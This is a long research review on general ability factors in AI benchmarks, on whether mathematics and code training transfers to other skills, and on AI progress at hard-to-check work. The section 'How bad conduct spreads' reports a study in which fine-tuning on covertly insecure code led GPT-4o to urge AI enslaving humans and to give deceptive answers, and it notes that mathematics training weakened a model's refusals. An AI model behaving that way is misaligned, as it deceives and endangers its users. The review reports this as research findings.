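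Zhu's data still had one dominant component in July 2026, almost two years after the first reasoning models. The factor has not disappeared, but because the benchmarks were different, the figures don't show whether it has weakened a little.

### Whether paid work needs a separate ability

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures. Zhu tested in two ways whether these economic benchmarks measure something that a general index misses, and got opposite results.

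The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu counted an additional factor only if it explained more variance than expected from a table of random numbers of the same size. The second component explained 7.6% of the variance, but random numbers can produce about 13%, so Zhu kept only one factor. Adjusting for release date also left one factor. The standard was hard to meet because the first component left only 20.6% of the variance unexplained, and a second would have needed to explain nearly two thirds of that.

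For the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead explained 81%, a small improvement but more than chance would likely produce. The improvement held for the two statistical methods that predicted best, but two others did worse with three factors than with the average.

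These results are compatible, because accounting for a minor ability can improve predictions slightly even if the ability is too small to count as a factor in a sample of 96. But the predictive test doesn't show that paid work requires a special ability, because the three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks. Zhu also never left out all four economic benchmarks at once, so scores on one kind of paid work could help predict scores on another.

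### What the factor cannot show about training

A general factor can appear even if training on one skill never improves another. Suppose there are twelve separate skills, and companies train every model on all of them, but some companies have larger budgets. If differences in budget give the scores on each skill a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds independent variation to each skill with a standard deviation of 1 point, any two skills will correlate at 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8. This is close to the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found. Adjusting for release date would not remove this correlation, because budgets also differ among companies that release models at the same time.

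A general factor is therefore equally consistent with the view that enough separate skills add up to general intelligence and the view that hard tasks build a shared ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally that performing well on many tasks doesn't require a single underlying trait. They imagine engineers designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer could train it to do well at all three without assuming that it needs "athletic intelligence".

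The correlations show that companies have not mainly been producing specialist models. If some companies' models were excellent at code and poor at science, while others' were the reverse, the correlation between those subjects would be low or negative. The factor is also useful to buyers, because a model's average score on familiar benchmarks predicts its score on a similar benchmark fairly well.

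### Whether any of the tests are social

Very few of these benchmarks involve dealing with people. Ilić and Gignac mostly used parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Krakauer's main results come from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

Kearns's 19 tasks include recognising sarcasm and a task about humorous changes to names. In the preferred analysis, both were strongly tied to the same factor as judging what caused an event, while logic puzzles were only moderately tied to it. This may be weak evidence of a separate ability to understand what people mean. But scores on the names task were also more closely related to model size than those on any other task, so larger models got better at it much as they did at everything else. Both tasks use multiple-choice questions about short texts, so they resemble a written test of emotional intelligence more than a conversation.

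The closest thing to a social task in the other studies is τ-Bench, in which a model handles requests from a simulated customer. Its loading on the general factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues was 0.82, so the factor accounts for 67% of the variance in models' scores on this benchmark. But the score depends on whether the model makes the right changes to a database and follows company policy, so a model that is rude to the customer can still get full marks. In Zhu's data, τ-Bench was less closely related to the other economic benchmarks than they were to each other, though nobody has shown that this is because it involves conversation.

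LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, comes closer to measuring how well a model pleases its users. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena. But people may vote for an answer because it is accurate or well laid out, so a high rating does not necessarily reflect social skill.

A factor found in one set of tests may not extend to different ones. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models picture puzzles like those common in human intelligence tests. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With about ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.57 to 0.68, so the result doesn't prove that visual reasoning is separate. Still, it shows why researchers shouldn't assume that a model's scores on written exams will predict its performance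 at something as different as negotiation.

Researchers could test whether social skill in AI models is separate from academic skill by having dozens of models negotiate with real people, then using Zhu's method to predict the results from academic benchmarks. If the benchmarks predicted negotiation results about as well as they predict each other, even among models released at the same time, it would be harder to argue that the two skills are separate.

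## Whether training a model on mathematics or code improves it at other things

Training a language model on mathematics often makes it better at programming and science questions. It helps much less with unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, and sometimes damages abilities the model already had. When researchers compare copies of the same model with and without this training, the results vary with the model and the training method. Some apparent gains shrink when researchers test the copy without the training differently.

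### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that were strong in mathematics. They compared each one with the model its developers had started from. The benchmarks covered mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. To measure how far gains in mathematics carried over, they defined a Transferability Index:

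index = average relative gain on the other tasks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the original score, so a rise from 10% to 15% is a gain of 50%. An index of 100 means the model improved as much on the other tasks as in mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse at them.

The training method predicted the index better than the model's size or design did. Some models had learned through supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions that usually come from a stronger model, and others through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. In the published comparison, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one.

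These models also differed in other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's long solutions and the other by reinforcement learning (RL). Imitation raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 49.8%, and RL raised it to 53.8%. But imitation lowered the programming score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%.

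For example, the RL copy's scores on the four mathematics benchmarks rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 175.9%. Its scores on the four that need little reasoning rose by 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. Its index for tasks that need little reasoning is therefore 51.6 ÷ 175.9 × 100 = 29.3.

Nearly 90% of the gain on those four benchmarks came from one test of conversation about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the index would be about 5. Relative gains give a lot of weight to tests where the original model did very badly.

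Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to how much each one changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it wrote itself, so training strengthens some of its existing habits and leaves most others alone. Imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained with reinforcement learning departed from the original model's preferred wording in only 14 places, compared with 158 for the one trained by imitation. Many of the imitation-trained model's new words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", belong in a mathematics solution.

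They also measured how far each copy's internal activity had moved from the original model's. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was almost the same, at 36.9 for the RL copy and 38.2 for the imitator. The imitator still did far worse, so the amount of internal change can't be the whole explanation. The resignation email suggests a more convincing one, that the imitator had learned to treat every request as a mathematics problem.

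### The same experiment a year later

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using the same collection of problems and the same Qwen model. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives scores in percent, with arrows from the score before reinforcement learning to the score after it.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma |
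|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
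| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Qwen got better at programming and science in both runs. It also got slightly better at following instructions and spotting false statements in the first run, but lost almost seven points on these in the rerun. Gemma, which was already good at mathematics, improved little at it and got slightly worse at science and planning.

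Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy can be misleading, as the planning scores show. In the original experiment, training on mathematics seemed to raise the planning score by 55 points. In the rerun, the gain was only 12 points because the same untrained model scored 54.3% instead of 10.7%. A score of 10.7% is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so the untrained model had probably failed to give its answers in the expected form. If so, most of the original gain came from learning to use that form.

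The index is also vulnerable to this. The rerun's Qwen scores give an index of about 125 for the four tasks that need little reasoning, even though the model got worse at two of them. The huge relative gain on CoQA outweighs both losses.

### Five ways of training on mathematics

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares five training methods: further pretraining on mathematical text, imitating answers from across science and engineering, imitating short mathematics solutions, imitating long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work, and reinforcement learning. It tests the resulting models on mathematics and eight benchmarks of general reasoning.

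Imitating short solutions was the least useful kind of training. It raised one model's score on school arithmetic from 40.7% to 72.4%, but lowered its scores on six of the eight general benchmarks. Training on answers from across science and engineering barely changed the average score on those eight benchmarks.

Further pretraining on mathematical text had mixed effects. DeepSeekMath, which started from a programming model, scored higher than that model on six of the eight benchmarks, and its average was about two points higher. Rho-Math, which started from a different model, improved on only four, and its average fell by about one point.

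Long solutions and reinforcement learning did the most to broaden reasoning. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on 817 long solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on GPQA rose by 10.2% in relative terms, and its score on a test of logic by 11.8%. It also began to write much longer answers in other subjects. So few examples can't have taught it much science, but they could have taught it to take longer over a question. Two models trained by reinforcement learning also beat their starting model on several kinds of reasoning.

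Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found an index of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for tasks that need little reasoning. Both teams therefore found that LIMO had become better at reasoning. Huan and colleagues' poor results for imitation may seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings because Zhou and colleagues had few tests on which thinking at length would be a handicap. Zhou and colleagues also relied mainly on models that other developers had already trained, so the five methods did not start from the same model.

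### Practice in other subjects

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared training on mathematics with training on chat. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a separate model, trained on human preferences, scored its replies without seeing correct answers.

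| Test | Untrained | Mathematics practice | Chat practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The chat copy serves as an active control group, like those in experiments on people. Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, but so did chat practice, so the gain doesn't show that mathematics is especially good for programming. Both copies also improved in more than answer format. Yin and colleagues examined the errors on MATH500 and found that mistakes in reasoning had fallen from 26.6% of answers to about 20% in both. They suggest that the model scoring the chat replies may have rated well-reasoned ones higher.

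Mathematics practice improved the model's conversation score on AlpacaEval less than half as much as chat practice did. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored about the same as the copy trained on mathematics. An AI judge decided which replies were better, so these scores measure how good a written reply looks more than skill with people.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each of six fields. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields. At logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output, and answering questions about tables, they mostly improved only when trained on the same kind of task. Training on all six fields together worked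 about as well for each field as training on that field alone, or better, though it also used six times as many examples.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on logic puzzles about who is lying raised its MATH500 score by 24 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But training on other subjects never brought its score on the puzzles above 33%, compared with 98% after training on them. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also reports gains in mathematics from such puzzles. Its puzzle-trained model scored 68.4% on MATH500, about level with the 69.0% of the developer's own finished version.

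Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look. Yang and colleagues' model scored about 40% on MATH500 before training, but Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.6% with different test settings. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model's MATH500 score rose from 13% to 65% after training on a different kind of mathematics. The original score was so low largely because the model did not present its final answers in the form the grader required.

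#### When practice does damage

Yang and colleagues trained their model on science until it scored 38.3% on GPQA, then trained it on mathematics, and its GPQA score fell to 25.4%. Guessing would score about the same, because each question has four options. When they trained the model on mathematics first and then science, it scored 40.8%. After training on science, then mathematics, then logic, it scored 64% on logic puzzles, compared with 88% after training on logic alone and 95% after training on a mix of all three subjects. Developers can therefore avoid some of the damage by mixing subjects, as NVIDIA did when it trained its main model, before it brought in the specialists.

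Training on harder problems can also do more harm to other skills. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on difficult ones. The model trained mainly on difficult problems scored 5.9 points higher on a competition exam but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks. This is some evidence against the view that hard tasks build a shared ability, because the harder problems made the model more specialized.

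### Games and textbooks

Games are a useful test of transfer because they look unlike school subjects. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which introduces a large set of automatically generated puzzles, reports that practice on games raised a model's algebra score by 21.8%. Practice on algorithmic tasks, which involve following a procedure, raised it by 29.1%. The model trained on games was still poor at them, so its improvement in algebra can't have come from skill at playing.

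In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on mathematics and code. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games, including mazes and arcade games drawn with text characters. They trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies and the untrained model on 3,100 new problems from Reasoning Gym. The untrained model got 56.0% right, the programming copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%.

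One reason for the gain is that the trained models finished more of their answers within the length limit. The untrained model ran out of space on 23% of its answers, compared with 7% for the games copy. When the researchers tightened the limit, the mathematics copy did about as well as the games copy or better. The games copy also showed no clear improvement in competition mathematics, where its score went from 78.6% to 78.4%, or in repairing real software, where it went from 9.6% to 7.2% on one benchmark. Training on games may be as good as training on mathematics for general puzzle-solving, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to make a model better at mathematics or software engineering.

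Training a model to look things up may transfer better to other tasks than training it to reason from passages chosen for it. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models practised proving theorems with a mathematics textbook. Those that learned to consult the book themselves also got better at searching documents and applying new information in other subjects, while those given fixed passages did not. This suggests that developers can train a habit of learning, which gives some support to people who equate generality with the ability to learn. However, all the trained models became worse at carrying out step-by-step procedures.

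### Practice in programming

The largest model in any of these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. It improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on a set of command-line tasks. It also completed five of 20 projects that take many hours, up from one, though its training included no projects of this kind.

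All six benchmarks involve programming, so this is fairly near transfer, but what the model learned may be more general. Before training, its failed attempts on one benchmark typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so it could already do most of what was needed. The training gave partial credit for each requirement the model met, but no credit if it broke something that had worked before. After training, the model covered the whole request, checked its work against the request instead of against its own program, and protected existing features. These habits would also be useful outside programming, for example in revising a contract.

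Mehta and colleagues tested only programming, not contracts or other kinds of work. They work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which a model trained only on office work improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The training and test tasks differed more in that experiment, and the result fits the idea that models learn how to carry a long task to completion.

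Code may also help earlier, in pretraining. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code produced relative gains of up to 8.2% in ordinary-language reasoning and up to 4.2% in general knowledge. The models also trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so the experiment shows that code is useful alongside such text but doesn't show that code could replace it.

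### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A model might improve at science after mathematics practice because it has learned a new way to reason, or because it now makes better use of something it learned in pretraining. To tell these apart, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

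1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that solves a problem only once in 200 attempts will seem unable to solve it in an ordinary test, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training then makes the model usually succeed on the first attempt, it has made the model more reliable at a problem it could already solve.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that models trained by reinforcement learning do better on the first attempt, but that the same models without this training overtake them when both get enough attempts. They concluded that the training mostly brings out abilities the models already have. Liu and colleagues replied the same year that longer training does let models solve problems that the original models could not.

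Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that a model's score with many attempts can either fall or rise after training. After mathematics practice, their Qwen model's first-attempt score on a 2024 competition exam rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but its score with 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two problems on the 30-problem exam. On BoxNet, a puzzle the model rarely solved before training, the first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

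Across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different methods the model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in 16 attempts by the untrained model. But a method the untrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Many of these methods were therefore probably rare rather than new.

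#### How a change of preference can look like transfer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a simple mathematical account in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours the strategies that worked in practice and suppresses the others. Among the favoured ones, the model keeps its old preferences. If training runs to its limit, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is

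old probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable ÷ old probability of all favoured strategies

Suppose that before training on mathematics, a model answers a certain kind of question by careful calculation 20% of the time, by checking every possible case 10% of the time and by first impressions 70% of the time. Suppose also that the training stops it using first impressions and leaves the other two strategies in the same proportion. If only calculation works on a new question of this kind, the model's chance of choosing a strategy that works rises from 20% to 20 ÷ (20 + 10) = 67%. If only first impressions work, as might be true of judging the tone of a letter, that chance falls from 70% to zero. A test would show strong transfer in the first case and serious damage in the second, although the model has learned no new strategy in either.

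This account fits the finding that models improve at mathematics after training on almost anything. Pretraining includes a lot of mathematics, so further training may only need to make a model work through problems properly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved at mathematics after training on a single example, or even when the rewards were random. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right. These effects were strongest in Qwen models, which most of the transfer experiments also use.

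But Cheng, Hao and colleagues found signs of new skill on tasks that pretraining had probably covered less. Their trained models solved logic puzzles that the original models still failed after many attempts. On a competition exam, the result depended on model size. The original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did.

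The distinction between making an existing ability more reliable and adding a new one matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and practice raises a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99%. The model could already do each step most of the time, but its chance of completing the whole proof rises from about 0.003% to 37%, which for most purposes is a new ability.

#### How narrow the training really is

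The dispute affects how to describe a model that got better at science after practising mathematics. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, the model learned the science during its extremely broad pretraining, and practising mathematics only helped it use that knowledge. Narrow training then did not produce the broad ability. Developers could still limit practice to a few subjects, but only for abilities that pretraining had already supplied. If reinforcement learning adds ability that carries over, practising mathematics could also help with work that pretraining hardly covered. The experiments on logic puzzles and tables suggest that this happens much less often.

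### Narrow training without pretraining

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, September 2026) describes a small language model that the physicist and journalist Aatish Bhatia trained only on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model had never read any human language. Its vocabulary was 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for the end of the game. It learned by imitating a million solutions from a conventional program.

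The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

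Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had probably seen few or no boards this easy. A person who can solve a badly scrambled board can also finish a nearly solved one because they know the goal, but the model had learned which move usually comes next on a scrambled board.

The model trained on 100 games isn't exactly comparable to Bhatia's, since it was much larger and was trained with reinforcement learning. But it had also been trained on a huge amount of text before the games, and training on the games then improved its algebra, whereas Bhatia's model had no other abilities for its training to bring out.

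### How bad conduct spreads

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model then produced claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and deceptive answers. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

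The researchers also trained a copy on the same flawed code, but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. That copy did not become malicious, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention to harm the user.

Betley and colleagues' training changed what GPT-4o tended to do across many situations, not what it was able to do. Pretraining had already taught the model how villains talk and what dangerous advice looks like, so a small amount of further training could make it act that way everywhere without teaching it anything new for each situation. Getting better at code does not give a model knowledge of contract law in the same way. Their result is therefore poor evidence that practice in one field makes a model competent in others.

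But some competence depends on habits. A model may be able to check its work, finish within the space allowed and think for longer, but not tend to do so. Much of the transfer in the experiments on games, chat and programming may have been habits like these spreading to other tasks. If so, transfer should be largest on tasks where a model has the knowledge but fails through carelessness, and smallest where it lacks the knowledge.

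Training on harmless material can also change how a model behaves. In an experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, a Qwen model refused fewer harmful requests after it was trained on mathematics. Its score on one test of refusals fell from 29.4% to 21.0%, and on another from 74.0% to 66.3%. Gemma's scores fell by less than two percentage points.

### Small models and short training

Apart from Kimi and GPT-4o, the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and several have only four billion. The training was also brief. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on a single computer with eight graphics processors. AI companies train far larger models on many more tasks and for much longer.

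It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Larger models know more from pretraining, so practice can bring out more. They may also learn new methods more easily, as the 32-billion-parameter model seemed to. But a model that already checks its work and answers in the right form has less to gain from practice that teaches those habits. Gemma improved less than Qwen in mathematics, programming and science, perhaps because its developers had already trained it in them.

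Several of the comparisons used only one training run per subject, so a difference of a point or two, like the one between games and mathematics, might not appear again if the training were repeated. Most of the tests also have short answers that a program can check. A company could settle much of this by training copies of a leading model on mathematics or other tasks, and publishing how each copy did at law, medicine and management.

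## AI progress on work whose quality is hard to check

People also use the leading AI models for open-ended work, such as giving legal advice or choosing what to research, where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good. If practice on checkable tasks builds a general ability, these models should be improving at open-ended work too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI is worse at open-ended tasks, but only a couple of years behind, and is improving rapidly at nearly all of them. Todd thinks checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but more slowly.

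### A lower level and a slower rate

Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Suppose models can manage checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but open-ended tasks of only up to three hours, and that both limits double every 3.6 months. Models' ability at open-ended work would then stay about 11 months behind their ability at checkable work, even as the gap between the two limits grew from 24 hours now to 48 hours after the next doubling.

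If the limit for open-ended tasks instead doubled every 7.2 months, it would still more than triple in a year, which most people would call rapid progress, but the lag would grow from 11 months to 17. Todd accepts that research judgement, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. If so, both sides would be partly right, because AI could be getting better at this work quickly while falling further behind.

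The choice of units also matters. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Measuring the lag in months avoids some of this problem, but someone still has to decide what level of skill at writing fiction matches a given level of skill at fixing software.

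### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was now doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the new rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

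The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

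Equal multiples of task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

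#### Tasks that need judgement

METR also gave models tasks that can't be scored automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers marked the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

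Performance is low but clearly improving, as Todd would expect. We can't tell from this whether models are improving more slowly than at software, because nobody knows how many months of progress in software would equal the step between those two grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

#### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI has also reported how well agents perform its employees' own tasks. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judged which ideas and results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up on where agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46%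 of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

How easy the work is to check doesn't explain this pattern alone, because a task can be easy to score and still be too hard. Programmers can usually test code, but the agents did worse at this difficult programming than at monitoring training, which probably requires some interpretation.

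*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. This slower growth supports the claim of a growing chasm better than a low score would, because it concerns the rate of progress. But the comparison covers only four months. OpenAI's staff have also been giving agents more complex work as the agents improve, so the October tasks may have been harder than the June ones, even if they were not longer.

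### Arguments, law and fiction

Todd bases his case on examples of progress in many fields. One is LMCA, a benchmark of over a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, created by the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts and models score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely their scores match. Todd finds steady, rapid improvement over the past three years and calculates that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

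That would be a considerable achievement, since nobody can look up whether a philosophical argument is good. But LMCA tests whether a model can judge arguments, not come up with them. It also treats the experts as correct, so a model that noticed a flaw they had missed would lose marks.

Law is closer to ordinary paid work. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for AI agents. According to Todd, GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The March figure comes from a results page for the benchmark's first version and the November figure from the current page, so the tasks may have differed.

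A rise from zero to 16% can also look more sudden than the underlying improvement. Suppose a task has 50 requirements and a model must meet all of them. A model that meets each one 90% of the time will complete the task 0.5% of the time, while a model that meets each one 96.4% of the time will complete it 16% of the time. The second model makes about a third as many mistakes, which is a real but much less dramatic improvement. A model that fails 84% of the time can still do a lot of useful work if a lawyer can quickly find and correct its mistakes. Spending on legal AI roughly tripled in 2026, so customers evidently expect some benefit.

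Creative writing is usually judged by what readers prefer. On Text Arena, part of the LMArena website, people compare models' stories side by side. Todd reports steady improvement among the best models, except for a brief decline with Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by well-known authors, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, more than half the time.

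A novel needs a coherent plot and characters worth following for 300 pages, so sales are a better test of whole books than readers' judgments of short passages. Todd says that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that these bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On those figures, these books earn less than half as much on average as other books. The figures also don't separate the model's contribution from that of the people who planned, edited and promoted the books.

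AI improved in all of these examples, which is strong evidence against the claim that it gets better only at checkable tasks. The examples are weaker evidence about tasks in general, because Todd could only use tasks that somebody had found a way to measure, and abilities that are very hard to score are less likely to have a benchmark.

### Research on open questions

Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence for a chasm is an experiment in which AI agents tried to do original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model usage, further credit for running experiments, and web access. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference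 submission.

The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed directions similar to the authors' own, then ruled them out using small or artificial datasets. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and it finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

The agent sent drafts to other AI systems for review, and across dozens of rounds its own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agent responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of designing better experiments. Recognising bad research and knowing how to improve it may therefore be partly separate abilities.

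The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Anonymous reviewers would have avoided this bias but might have been less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

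The same model did well at AI safety research when it had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in other models. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so an agent could propose a training method, try it for about half an hour, look at the score and try again. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but their methods did worse than the agents'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

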